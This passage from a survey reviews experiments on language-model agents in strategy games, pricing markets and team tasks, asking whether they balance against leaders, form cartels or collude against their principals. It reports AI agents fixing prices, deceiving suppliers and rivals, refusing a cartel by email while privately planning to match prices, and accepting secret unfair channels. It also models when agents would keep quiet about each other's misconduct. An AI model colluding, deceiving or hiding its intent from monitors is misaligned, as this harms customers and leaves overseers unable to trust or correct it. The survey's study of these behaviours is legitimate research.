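Each follower wants the leader blocked but would rather the other did it. The two small kettle shops had the same problem over who should complain to the marketplace operator. Waiting makes the leader harder to block. A leader on 17 can win with a 3 or a 5, so the followers can be sure of stopping it only if one chooses 3 and the other 5. A leader on 19 can win with any of the three moves, and two followers can match at most two of them.

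To measure the effect of different strategies, lechmazur included some simple scripts that never talk. One tries to block any leader within five steps of winning by matching its finishing move. It won 31% of its games. Three scripts that estimate opponents' moves as the blocker does, but don't try to block, won between 30% and 33%. By this comparison, blocking hardly changed the blocker's chances, perhaps because opportunities to block were rare. A script that always chooses 5 won 42%, but it differs from the blocker in other ways too, so blocking may not explain the gap.

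The language models understood the free-riding problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told another player, "I'm not being your personal bodyguard anymore while you free-ride to victory." Others were willing to lose in order to punish someone. Claude Opus 4.5 said it was sacrificing its own game so that a rival wouldn't benefit from lying. If that rival was ahead, the moves alone might look like balancing, but the stated reason was the rival's dishonesty. lechmazur chose these quotes to be entertaining, so they don't show how common each motive was. The best models still won far more than a third of their games, with GPT-5 winning 64% and o3 winning 63%.

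### Deals that nobody enforces

In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed a war game that depends more on negotiation. Four players fight over 12 territories, and the first to control two secretly assigned regions wins. Players can attack each other, send troops to strengthen an opponent, or make private deals, which the rules don't enforce. Over more than 1,100 games, the researchers changed the instructions or options of one agent at a time to see what helped it win.

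| Change to the agent | Share of games it won |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| It can't negotiate with anyone | 12.3% |
| It is told to deal with only one opponent | 16.7% |
| It is told to bargain harder | 30.9% |
| It is told to seek more support | 30.9% |
| It is told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% |

All of these differences from the unchanged agent are statistically significant except the one for dealing with a single opponent. An agent that couldn't negotiate won little more than half as often, so three players might be able to hold back a leader just by refusing to deal with it. They would first have to work out who the leader was. Each player sees only its own territories and those next to them, and doesn't know what the others need to win, though players can trade information.

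Some players were much stronger than the rest, and opponents didn't keep their win rates down. In 82 games with one human and three AI agents, the humans won 41.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6% from the same starting positions.

The agents' generosity may have helped. They reached a deal in 94% of their negotiations and promised to send an opponent troops in roughly 40% of deals, compared with about 6% for humans. An agent that agrees to nearly everything is as easy for the leader to recruit as it is for a coalition. The agents kept about 70% of their agreements, a higher rate than the Diplomacy figures suggest, though O'Neill and colleagues counted different kinds of promises in a different way.

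### Games with a ruler

Other researchers have made one player dominant from the start. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave four copies of the same model a shared pool of $120. The game lasted up to 12 rounds, and an ordinary agent could take up to $30 in each. The pool collapsed if less than $12 remained after a round; otherwise it doubled, up to the original $120. Borah compared groups of equals with groups that had one of three kinds of ruler.

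| Ruler | What the ruler can do | Fall in the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Boss | Choose last, after seeing what the others took | 34.5% |
| King | Also take everything that is left | 72.7% |
| King who can lie | Also announce a false figure for the pool before the others choose | 87.3% |

The average fall across the three versions and eleven models was 64.9%. Each model had only five runs per version, but the direction is clear. The pool collapsed sooner for models whose rulers took more.

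Most of these kings were short-sighted as well as greedy. An agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves, so a king who takes the last $60 gets 20 instead of 15 that round but leaves nothing in the pool. But with GPT-4o in every role, all the runs with a truthful king lasted to the end.

We can't tell from this whether weak agents would combine against a king, because they couldn't talk to one another, punish him or remove him. Their only defence was to take more before he could. If all three took the maximum, only $30 would be left for him, but the pool would then be close to collapse. The experiment does show why weak agents might want to balance. Walt's theory implies that the kings who emptied the pool would be much more likely to provoke a coalition than GPT-4o's kings, although both had the same powers. A version in which the other three agents could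 vote to limit the king would test this directly.

### More players, more war

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) varied the number of players but kept them equal. In each period, every player chooses to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. From best to worst, a player's outcomes are attacking a peaceful opponent, shared peace, mutual attack, and staying peaceful while someone else attacks. Chupilkin ran 80 games of each version, divided among four models. The last column is calculated from the published numbers of attackers.

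| Version | Games that ended in war | Share of all players who attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Two players | 65% | 49% |
| Three players | 81.3% | 62% |
| Two players who can send messages | 42.5% | 26% |
| Two players who know the game lasts ten periods | 100% | 83% |

The models became more willing to strike first when there were three players instead of two, since a larger share of players attacked. War also became more common, but that would happen even if each player were no more aggressive, because any one of them can start it. Claude Sonnet never went to war in the basic two-player game and did so in 30% of the three-player games.

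In the three-player games, no player was stronger than the others and an attack had no particular target, so the 65 wars are not evidence that agents gang up when there are more of them. Exactly two players attacked in 18 of the wars, but neither had chosen the third as a victim. All three attacked in 33 of them. These players were afraid of being caught unprepared or saw a chance to gain, and were not trying to balance against a stronger player.

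Letting two players message each other made them more peaceful. Chupilkin didn't test messaging with three players, which would be more relevant here because two of them could plan an attack on the third.

### Restraining an ally

An alliance faces a version of the same problem when its strongest member threatens the others. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) simulated American pressure on Denmark to give up Greenland. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games. Adl and Williams treat restraining the United States as a free-riding problem among its allies and assume that joint resistance works only if enough members take part, as in the five-agent revolt.

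All eight models escalated more when the instructions presented American coercion as a real possibility. In the English-language games, stressing international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation almost back to its usual level. The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in 1.9% of games, and only three of the models achieved it.

More escalation wouldn't show that a coalition had formed, though, because escalation would also rise if each government threatened the United States separately or if the United States itself became more aggressive. Using one agent to play NATO also removes much of the problem Adl and Williams want to study, because that agent doesn't have to persuade dozens of governments to act together. Because the scenario uses real names, and the models were probably trained on a lot of commentary about Greenland, they may repeat what commentators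 expect governments to do instead of working out what would serve their side.

### What a better test would need

These experiments differ in whether balancing was even possible.

| Experiment | Can players see who is strongest? | Can they combine against that player? |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy | Only by judging past play | Yes, by voting |
| Del Giudice and colleagues | They can see which family is largest, if there are labels | Barely, and not in the groups of nine |
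| Duffy and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| lechmazur | Yes | Yes, but a player who blocks gives up a move |
| O'Neill and colleagues | Rarely | Yes, if they find out who it is |
| Borah | Yes | No |
| Chupilkin | Nobody is stronger | No |
| Adl and Williams | Yes | Partly, because one agent plays all of NATO |

Diplomacy is the best test of these games, but it has only one winner, so players may attack the leader just to improve their own chances of winning. Instructions can also encourage players to team up. In O'Neill and colleagues' game, agents started private conversations with a tool called "Collude", and their instructions told them to form alliances and use the conversations to strengthen their position, so alliances there are unsurprising.

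Agents may also be playing a part. DeepSeek's R1 changed its personality depending on which country it was playing, according to Every. O'Neill and colleagues warn that a harmless-looking game was enough to draw out deception that models would refuse if asked for it directly. An agent that betrays its allies in Diplomacy might therefore behave differently when handling a company's accounts. The games could also understate how readily models turn on a strong opponent. Murphy points out that the players in *Agent Island* get no reward for winning, and models might try harder to remove a strong opponent if they had something to lose.

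Another limitation is that most of these games have only two to seven players. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) shows that larger groups can behave in qualitatively different ways. In the experiment, copies of one model meet in random pairs, and each chooses one of two words. They gain points if their words match and lose points if they don't. Each copy has a memory of its last five meetings. The whole group usually ends up using the same word.

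The group's choice didn't always follow from what its members preferred at the start. Individual copies of the model Llama preferred one word of a certain pair, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. In small groups, a few lucky early matches could decide the result. Beyond a certain size, a group that reached agreement always chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents for one model and pair of words to around 10,000 for another. To study large groups, Flint and colleagues measured how the models responded to every possible memory and simulated the agents from those measurements.

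This result is a good reason not to assume that a thousand agents will treat a leader as seven do, although these agents were all copies of one model and were choosing a word rather than competing for power. If coordination against a leader spread in the same way, small groups might oppose the leader only some of the time, while large groups might always or never do so. Game theory also suggests that group size matters, because the best shots in a truel do worse as more players join.

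Duffy and colleagues' software could already support a more direct test. It can save a position and replay a single phase of the game 30 to 120 times, using about one-eightieth of the text that complete games would need. An experimenter could take a position in which France is well ahead, make a second version in which Germany leads, and compare whom the other powers attack. The experiment would need several such pairs, because some countries are easier to attack than others. The instructions could ask each power to finish the phase with as many supply centres as possible, without mentioning victory. Taking a centre from the leader would then be worth no more than taking one from anyone else. If the other powers still attacked France when France was ahead and Germany when Germany was ahead, profit would be a much less convincing explanation for the attacks.

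## Market and auction experiments

Cartels, groups of sellers who keep their prices high together, are a good test of whether AI agents can sustain a coalition. In most strategy games, an alliance against the leader eventually has to break up because only one player can win, but the sellers in a cartel can all keep doing well as long as none of them undercuts the rest.

### How a cartel holds without a contract

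Price-fixing is usually illegal, so no court will enforce a cartel's agreement. Each member has to find it worthwhile to keep its price high, and the standard explanation is that the others would punish it for cutting its price.

Suppose n identical sellers offer the same product. If they all charge the monopoly price, which is what a single seller would charge, they make a total profit of Π a week, or Π/n each. A seller who undercuts the others by a cent takes all the customers and makes almost Π, but only for one week. The others then cut their prices to cost permanently, so no seller makes a profit after that.

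The discount factor, δ, is how much a dollar due next week is worth to a seller today. It is lower for an impatient seller, or for one who thinks the market may soon close. Staying in the cartel is worth

Π/n + δΠ/n + δ²Π/n + … = (Π/n)/(1 − δ),

and cheating is worth Π. The seller stays if (Π/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ Π, which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two sellers therefore need a discount factor (δ) of at least 0.5, three need 0.67 and five need 0.8. If Π is $1,200 and δ is 0.6, each of two sellers can expect 600/0.4 = $1,500 from staying in the cartel and $1,200 from cheating, so the cartel holds. With a third seller, staying is worth 400/0.4 = $1,000, so each would rather cheat.

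If the sellers have unequal shares, a seller with share s will keep to the cartel only if its discount factor δ is at least 1 − s, assuming it could serve the whole market. The large kettle shop, with half of all sales, needs a δ of at least 0.5, and the small shops, with a quarter each, need at least 0.75. The small shops are therefore the most likely to cheat, and a large shop that wants the cartel to last may have to give them some of its customers.

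Slow detection also makes cheating more attractive. If cheating takes two weeks to detect, two sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.71, instead of 0.5, to sustain collusion. If sellers know which week is the last, they all cheat in it because nobody can punish them afterward. That removes the reason to cooperate in the week before, and so on back to the first week. Even when the discount factor is high enough, a cartel is possible but not guaranteed, because selling at cost every week is also an equilibrium.

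### From learning algorithms to language models

In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple pricing programs could learn to charge high prices without communicating. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how profitable each action has been in each situation, usually picks the best one and sometimes tries another at random. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

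Fish and colleagues later put language models in a similar market. The models also kept prices above the competitive level, under several wordings of their instructions. The evidence that they punished each other was less direct. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) says it came from correlations between a seller's price and its rival's previous price, from what the models wrote, and from restarting them with plans Fish's team had planted.

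### Sellers who can talk

The agents in those markets couldn't talk to each other. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when sellers can. Five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded metal for 30 rounds, and each could trade one lot a round. Each lot was worth $80 to each seller and $100 to each buyer, which makes $90 the competitive price. The auction matched the highest bids with the lowest asks, and each matched pair traded at the average of their two prices.

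In the basic version, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers. The instructions didn't suggest using the messages to collude. A separate model read the sellers' private reasoning, but not their messages, and scored how far each seller intended to coordinate.

Some sessions added oversight. Another model read the messages, and the instructions included a warning that colluding sellers would lose their trading licences. If the model found strong evidence of collusion, sellers could send only five characters at a time from then on. Other sessions added urgency with a note in which the chief executive said that management was tracking the average price of each agent's completed trades and would decommission any agent that failed to maintain healthy margins.

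| Condition | Average trade price (95% interval) | Sellers' total profit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 (86.18–89.69) | $613 (385–919) |
| Messages | $90.52 (88.06–92.87) | $451 (381–521) |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 (85.15–87.30) | $365 (258–481) |
| Messages and urgency | $96.26 (95.84–96.60) | $378 (200–593) |
| Messages, oversight and urgency | $96.16 (95.65–96.55) | $450 (326–579) |

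Sellers who could exchange messages planned to coordinate significantly more often, and their asking prices moved closer together over time. The effect on trade prices is less certain because the intervals overlap. Talking did not obviously help the sellers. Dividing total profit by the average profit per trade suggests that they made roughly 43 of the 150 possible trades, against about 79 for sellers who couldn't talk. They seem to have held out for prices that buyers wouldn't pay, though they turned more of their high asks into profit towards the end. This would probably fail the payoff test in Foxabbott and colleagues' definition of collusion, which requires every colluder to gain.

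Urgency produced by far the highest prices, but possibly not through collusion. An agent that management scores on the average price of its completed trades has reason to refuse low-priced trades whatever the other sellers do. The same division gives about 23 trades in these sessions, which is consistent with such refusals. Sellers' coordination scores were very high from the first round, but five agents who each decide to hold out under the same instructions could look coordinated to a model reading their reasoning. Running the urgent version without messages would help to distinguish collusion from independent refusal.

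Oversight lowered prices when it was the only pressure, but made almost no difference when combined with the chief executive's note. The sellers then faced two stronger parties, a regulator who could take their licences and a management that could decommission them, and they priced as management wanted. Management also gave them a specific number to raise, so it isn't clear that its threat had more effect than the regulator's.

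Sellers running GPT-4.1 coordinated somewhat more than those running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were more willing to compromise with buyers. Average trade prices were $91.44 for the GPT-4.1 sellers, $88.63 for the Claude sellers and $89.37 for a mixed group, but the intervals around these averages overlap.

### What weakens a cartel

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether high prices survive when sellers use different models, with different goals and data, as real sellers often will. Most of the agents ran on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each agent had data on its own past prices, sales and profits, but not on how customers would respond to a new price. The researchers made agents patient or impatient by changing the time horizon in their instructions.

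| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
| Two impatient | About 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to data | 7% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that is still learning | 8% |
| Two patient, one running a larger model | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
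| Five patient | 3% |

The products in this market were similar rather than identical, so a price war lowers profits without wiping them out. If a seller earns C in the cartel, D while cheating and N in the price war, it needs

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

For example, if a seller earns 20 per period in a cartel, 24 in the period it cheats and 16 per period once the others punish it, it gains by staying in only if its discount factor, the weight it gives next period's profit relative to this period's, is at least 4/8, or 0.5. This condition must hold for every seller, so one impatient seller is enough to break a cartel. Unequal data also weakens cartels, because a seller who can't see its rival's past prices can't tell cheating from a bad week and doesn't know when to punish.

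The fall from three sellers to five also fits the theory, but the rise from two to three doesn't. Part of that rise may come from the benchmark, since the competitive price usually falls when another seller joins, so the same high price is a larger percentage above it. The three sellers also took longer to settle on a price.

Keppo and colleagues found that a language model paired with a Q-learner never settled into a stable high price with it within 1,000 periods. In that sense the pairing disrupted collusion entirely, as they conclude, but customers still paid 8% extra while the Q-learner was learning. That is slightly more than customers paid when the sellers had unequal data, which the researchers rate as stronger collusion because they also consider whether prices settle.

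A difference in model size hardly mattered. The larger model set the price and the smaller one followed, which made it easier for them to coordinate. This is closer to bandwagoning than to balancing, although the larger model was only a better reasoner and had no more market power than the smaller one.

There is some evidence from real markets that diversity helps customers. Assad and colleagues found that pricing software raised margins at German petrol stations only where all the local competitors had adopted it.

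Keppo and colleagues judge collusion by prices rather than by how agents reach them, arguing that high prices are what harm consumers. They also argue that measuring outcomes is the only feasible approach at present because language models are so opaque. The first point is fair, but a regulator who wants to lower prices needs to know why they are high.

### Is anyone enforcing the cartel?

High prices are not always evidence of collusion. Tran and Yu placed prices on an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, scored 13.1 before any training in the market, far above the monopoly level. But it earned only 13% of the competitive profit and did not respond to its rival, so it was pricing badly.

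A cartel depends on what its members would do if one of them cheated, and in a working cartel that may never happen. Tran and Yu therefore made it happen:

1. They let two agents run a market and saved its state.
2. They copied the market, including each agent's history and notes and the random numbers that would affect its later choices.
3. In the copy, they forced one agent to cut its price for a single period.
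4. They compared the other agent's next prices in the copy and in the original.

Suppose both sellers charge 1.81, and one is forced to cut its price to 1.63 in the copy. If the other then charges 1.63 in the copy but stays at 1.81 in the original, it has matched the full cut, which is a response of 1. A response above zero isn't enough to show punishment, because a seller that cares only about this period's profit also lowers its price when its rival does, with a response of 0.29 to 0.44. To count as enforcement, the response has to be larger than that, and the cut has to lose money for the seller who made it.

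They also checked whether the test could detect punishment where they knew it existed. Q-learners responded to a price cut with one 1.3 times as large, which made cheating unprofitable, as Calvano and colleagues had found. The test also detected punishment by a language model instructed to punish. They then multiplied every price by ten, which leaves a real equilibrium at the same point on the index but moves an agent that always picks prices near a particular number.

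Tran and Yu then trained copies of Qwen3-0.6B by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to repeat whatever earned it more. Each copy trained against a different rival and then played against a copy of itself.

| Rival in training | Price index | Profit index | Response to a 10% cut | Did the test find enforcement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0 | No |
| A seller that copies its last price | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0 | No |
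| A seller that keeps cheating | 1.16 | 0.96 | 1 | Yes, in four of nine training runs |

The last two pairs charge almost the same price and earn the same profit, which is close to that of a full monopoly, but only one pair can enforce its price.

The agent that trained against the price-copying seller learned that undercutting brings prices down, so it stopped undercutting. The seller never cut its price first, so the agent never had to respond to a cut. When the agent later met a copy of itself, neither undercut the other, though neither would have punished a cut. Of the four explanations for joint conduct, this is correlated behaviour, since the two would presumably charge the same prices as they do now even if neither could see the other's.

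The cheating rival undercut the monopoly price by 10–25% in about half of all periods. A severe price war would have stopped it for ten periods at a time, but the agent learned to match the cuts instead. Two copies of this agent can punish each other, but only weakly. Cuts of up to 5% are still profitable, cuts of 10% roughly break even, and cuts of 20% lose money. In two of the nine runs, the copies undercut each other into a price war, although neither had been trained to fight one.

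None of the language models learned the price war on its own, even though it would have been profitable. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model tries, and these models tried the price war between 5 and 23 times in roughly 40,000 chances. Q-learners try everything, and 49 out of 50 learned it with 30 times as much experience as the language models, but only one in 50 did with the same amount. When Tran and Yu replaced one response in ten with a price war during training, the language models did learn to wage it, but in three of four runs they did so mostly in situations like those where they had been forced to.

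These agents therefore had the most difficulty learning the punishment in the textbook condition. That is somewhat reassuring, but the trained models were very small by current standards, with at most 4 billion parameters.

Larger models that had instructions but no training in the market also rarely punished rivals. In the pricing game, only one of nine did, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which fully matched a rival's 10% price cut. It reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions, and its average profit wasn't significantly above the competitive level. Most of the other high prices moved when the currency was changed, which indicates that they came from agents fixating on particular numbers.

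The agents' statements were a poor guide to their behavior. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and some of the open models did so in up to 16%, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. The correlation that Fish and colleagues had used as evidence of punishment was also weak evidence, because it appeared even with an agent instructed to care only about the current period, and such an agent has no reason to punish anyone.

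The same problem appears in a second market, where two traders know what an asset is worth. Buying or selling too much moves the price against them, so a cartel would trade less than two competitors. After training against itself, Qwen3-0.6B earned 1.15 times the competitive profit, about as much as a perfect cartel would. But it didn't react when its rival traded more aggressively, and it traded exactly the same way when it had no rival.

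The test forces a price cut that lasts one period, so it would miss agents that punish only repeated cheating. It also needs a market that researchers can copy, which rules out most real ones. Tran and Yu warn against reading their results as evidence that language models can't collude.

The two kinds of high price call for different remedies. A single new seller can profit by undercutting the others if nobody punishes it, and customers get a lower price, but if the others do punish undercutting, the newcomer may soon learn to charge as much as they do.

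### Cartels among vending machines

The agents in the studies above chose little except a price, but those in Vending-Bench Arena, run by the testing company Andon Labs, have more to decide. Each agent manages its own vending machine at a shared location for a simulated year. It buys stock, negotiates with suppliers, handles complaints and can email its competitors. Its score is the money it has at the end.

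In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 arranged with competitors to fix the price of bottled water, which rose to $3. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, it then congratulated itself: "My pricing coordination worked!" Its successor, Opus 4.7, also formed cartels.

Anthropic traced some of this misconduct to training. Its *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8, explains that training Opus 4.7 on business skills and on withstanding hostile agents had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, so the company left this training out for Opus 4.8. Anthropic doesn't mention cartels specifically in this explanation.

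The cartels became less common once the training was removed, though Anderson writes that they disappeared. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found price-fixing, but none of the earlier models' deception or attempts to gain power over competitors. In one case, Opus 4.8 raised its main drink prices by about 34% after agreeing to collude. It often threatened a price war against agents that broke such agreements.

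Removing the training may well have helped, but comparing two models isn't a controlled experiment, because they can differ in many other ways. Opus 4.8 was also much worse at business than Opus 4.7. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers and got worse prices from honest ones. An agent that negotiates badly may form fewer cartels because it makes fewer good deals of any kind. When Opus 4.8 turned down an unethical plan, it seemed worried about the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had objected on ethical grounds.

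The next model, Claude Fable 5, reversed some of the improvement. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). With so few runs, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten even if both models were equally inclined to collude. In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 still finished behind both.

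NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that Fable 5 once turned down a cartel by email while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. A monitor that read only the emails would have recorded a refusal. Matching prices doesn't prove collusion, though, and only forcing a competitor to cut its price could show whether Fable 5 would have punished the cut.

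In a game in July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that the agents, who were all paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks, sell them for no less than $2.15. According to the account quoted by Reece (2026), Sol cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed. It gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin to take its partners' customers, which is the temptation in the textbook model.

Claude Opus 5 sold no water the next day and also cut its price to $2.14, according to the Ukrainian report *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026). This could be punishment, but an ordinary competitor would have done the same. Opus 5 declined to report Sol to the simulated management. Sol, however, reported Opus 5 for breaking the agreement, which Sol had already broken, and demanded that the management enforce the cartel with a fine or disqualification. The management never intervened.

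Newer models may be less prone to collusion. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion between those three models, though all of them deceived suppliers. They played only four Arena games together.

All of these agents were in a simulation, and often knew it. In one case, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. This makes it hard to say how these models would behave with real customers and under real competition law.

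### How far a cartel resembles balancing

A cartel and a balancing coalition both need members who trust each other enough to act together, and both can fail when a member cheats. But the sellers in these experiments had no powerful opponent to combine against, and profit is enough to explain why they raised prices. The double auction had as many buyers as sellers, and both sides had the same amount to gain from a trade. In the pricing games, an equation determined how much customers bought, so they could respond to higher prices only by buying less.

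Where power was a factor, stronger agents sometimes used it against a weaker one. After a competitor left a price agreement, Opus 4.8 told it that Opus and another seller had "far deeper reserves" and would outlast it in a price war. Fable 5 planned to make a rival depend on buying stock from it so that it could dictate the rival's prices. These accounts describe the kind of pressure that balancing theory predicts the weak will resist.

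Some cartels are closer to balancing. If many small farms sell to one supermarket chain, they may agree on a minimum price because the chain is too strong for any of them to bargain with alone. To test whether agents respond to a buyer's strength, an experimenter could have the same sellers face either one large buyer or many small ones. Scripted buyers would bid identically in both versions, so price fixing would be equally profitable. Sellers that only pursue profit should collude equally often in both versions, while sellers that are balancing should collude more against the large buyer.

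Cartel theory also applies to agents that agree not to report each other's misconduct. Any of them could break the agreement at any time for a reward from the overseer, just as a cartel member can undercut the agreed price. Suppose silence is worth v a week to an agent, and a single report earns it R but ends the arrangement. The agent will stay silent as long as v/(1 − δ) ≥ R, where δ is its weekly discount factor. If it expects the overseer to replace it next week, δ is near zero, so even a modest reward should be enough to make it report. An agent that expects to work with the same partners for a year would need a much larger reward.

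## Experiments in which agents can side with each other against their principal

A cartel of sellers' agents takes money from customers, whom the agents don't work for, but an agent that covers up for another agent, or bends a shared task to suit itself and a partner, harms its own principal. Several experiments from 2026 gave agents a chance to side with each other in roughly this way. None varied the overseer's power to see whether agents would then combine against it, so they can't test balancing directly. They are more useful for judging the other explanations of joint conduct, namely profit, fellow feeling between AIs and correlated behaviour.

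### A private channel inside a team

In *Colosseum*, Nakamura and colleagues studied teams of agents with a single shared goal. They gave each team a distributed constraint optimization problem, in which each agent controls part of a joint decision, such as which job it will do. The score for a combination of choices is the sum of many smaller scores, each of which depends on only a few of the choices. The team tries to find the combination with the highest total. Agents have private information about their own skills or schedules, so they talk before choosing.

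Because the score is an explicit formula, the researchers can work out afterwards what would have happened if some agents had chosen differently. They use two main measures:

- The team's regret is F(x\*) − F(x), where F is the team's score, x is what the agents chose and x\* is the best combination available.
- The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside it. An agent's own regret is the most it could have earned by changing only its own choice, minus what it did earn.

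In an invented example, agents A, B and C must divide three software tickets, and their rewards depend on their skills. If two agents pick the same ticket, each loses 3 points.

| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Agent B | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Agent C | 9 | 3 | 4 |

The best division gives ticket 2 to A, ticket 3 to B and ticket 1 to C, for a total of 19 points, of which A and B earn 10 and C earns 9. Suppose A and B privately agree to take tickets 1 and 2 and talk C into taking ticket 3. A and B then earn 14 and C earns 4, for a total of 18. The team's regret is only 1, although C has lost 5. C could have earned 6 by taking ticket 1 anyway, so its own regret is 2. Neither A nor B could have done better by switching, so their regret is 0 and the coalition's advantage is 2 − 0 = 2.

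A principal who looked only at the total would see a small shortfall and might well attribute it to a misunderstanding. The coalition's advantage can also fail to show a loss. If the penalty for picking the same ticket were 6 points per agent instead of 3, C would have had no better choice, so its regret and the coalition's advantage would both be 0, even though C had lost just as much.

In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen members of a team a private channel, but did not change the instructions or tell the two agents to collude. The researchers ran the same problems with and without the channel on 19 models, and had another model rate the messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

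The channel raised the average rating by 0.51 points, with a 95% interval of 0.35 to 0.71. It didn't reliably help the agents that had it. Their advantage rose by 0.31 on average, but the interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19. The advantage went up in 11 of the 19 models, which is about what we'd expect if the channel made no difference. GPT-4.1-mini showed a significant gain in a longer test, but the researchers had picked that model because its gain looked large in the first test, so they treat the result as exploratory.

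The term "collusion on paper" describes agents that plan to collude in their messages and then often choose as if they hadn't. Even agents instructed to collude did this. Pairs of Kimi K2 agents gained little from colluding, even when they chose before everyone else and had better options, apparently because they weren't good enough at coordinating. Telling Kimi K2 agents to deceive their teammates raised the coalition's advantage less than telling them to maximize their joint reward.

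The agents without such instructions may not have been planning anything bad. In one published message from a private channel, an agent says which job it will take, suggests another for its partner and proposes that they avoid duplicates, which is what the team needs. A rating of 2 on one of the judge's scales means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, so half a point isn't much. The channel also gave the two agents more room to talk, and the experiment can't separate the effect of this from the effect of secrecy. A second channel that everyone could read would help to separate the two effects.

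When instructed to maximize the pair's reward, 15 of the 19 models gained an advantage, but they were seeking profit on request. Without the instructions, there was no reliable joint gain for any of the four explanations to account for.

One result that matters for supervision comes from a simulated hospital system in which most agents ran a department and one controlled the supplies. Coalitions that included the supplies agent usually achieved the goals the researchers had given them, while coalitions of departments often failed. When the supplies agent's coalition was told to enrich itself, it usually gained an advantage, while the team's regret stayed about the same as without collusion. Coalitions therefore did best with the most powerful agent on their side. But the researchers chose the members, so we don't know whom the agents would have picked.

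### Accepting an unfair advantage

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether agents would accept a private channel when they were free to refuse it. The victims were other players in a game, not a principal, but the experiment is still relevant to supervision because it also tested whether agents would later admit to accepting it.

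In one of the two games, Liar's Bar, four players lay cards face down and say what the cards are, and only the next player can challenge the claim. An agent is offered either a secret channel to one other player or secret strategic hints for the two of them. The standard offer describes the tool as secret and unfair to the others. An agent that accepts must choose a partner, and the tool works only if the partner agrees too.

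Ten of the 12 models in the main experiment accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused. But when the offer described the same private tools without calling them unfair, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. When the offer raised ethical concerns, acceptance by the larger models fell to 16% or less.

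Profit accounts for some of this. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximize points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, and DeepSeek-R1's fell to 24%. But GPT-4.1 still always accepted the channel, and the eight open-weight models behaved as before. Some models may have been going along with whoever seemed to be running the game. When the offer no longer came from the game's designer, acceptance of the channel fell from 100% to 0% for Qwen2.5-7B and to 52% for GPT-4.1, although most models didn't change much.

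Many alliances didn't form because the chosen partner had to agree. When GPT-4.1 accepted the hints, it chose Claude as its partner 97% of the time. Claude always refused, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance. GPT-4.1 may have been bandwagoning if it took Claude for the strongest player, but we can't tell whether it did from its choice of partner alone.

Among four small models that went on to play with the channel, colluders challenged other players' claims 31% of the time, compared with 98% for players without the channel, and scored about 32 points a game instead of 10. Nearly three-quarters of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other. The strategic hints had a similar effect on challenges, but this result is less informative because the hints included instructions for partners not to challenge each other.

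Zeng and Rudzicz repeated the offers with four newer models. The last column shows how often the agent accepted when its instructions also said that an outside evaluator could see its decision.

| Model | Channel, described as unfair | Hints, described as unfair | Channel, neutral description | Hints, neutral description | Hints, neutral, evaluator can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 68% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
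| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 28% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 56% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 22% |

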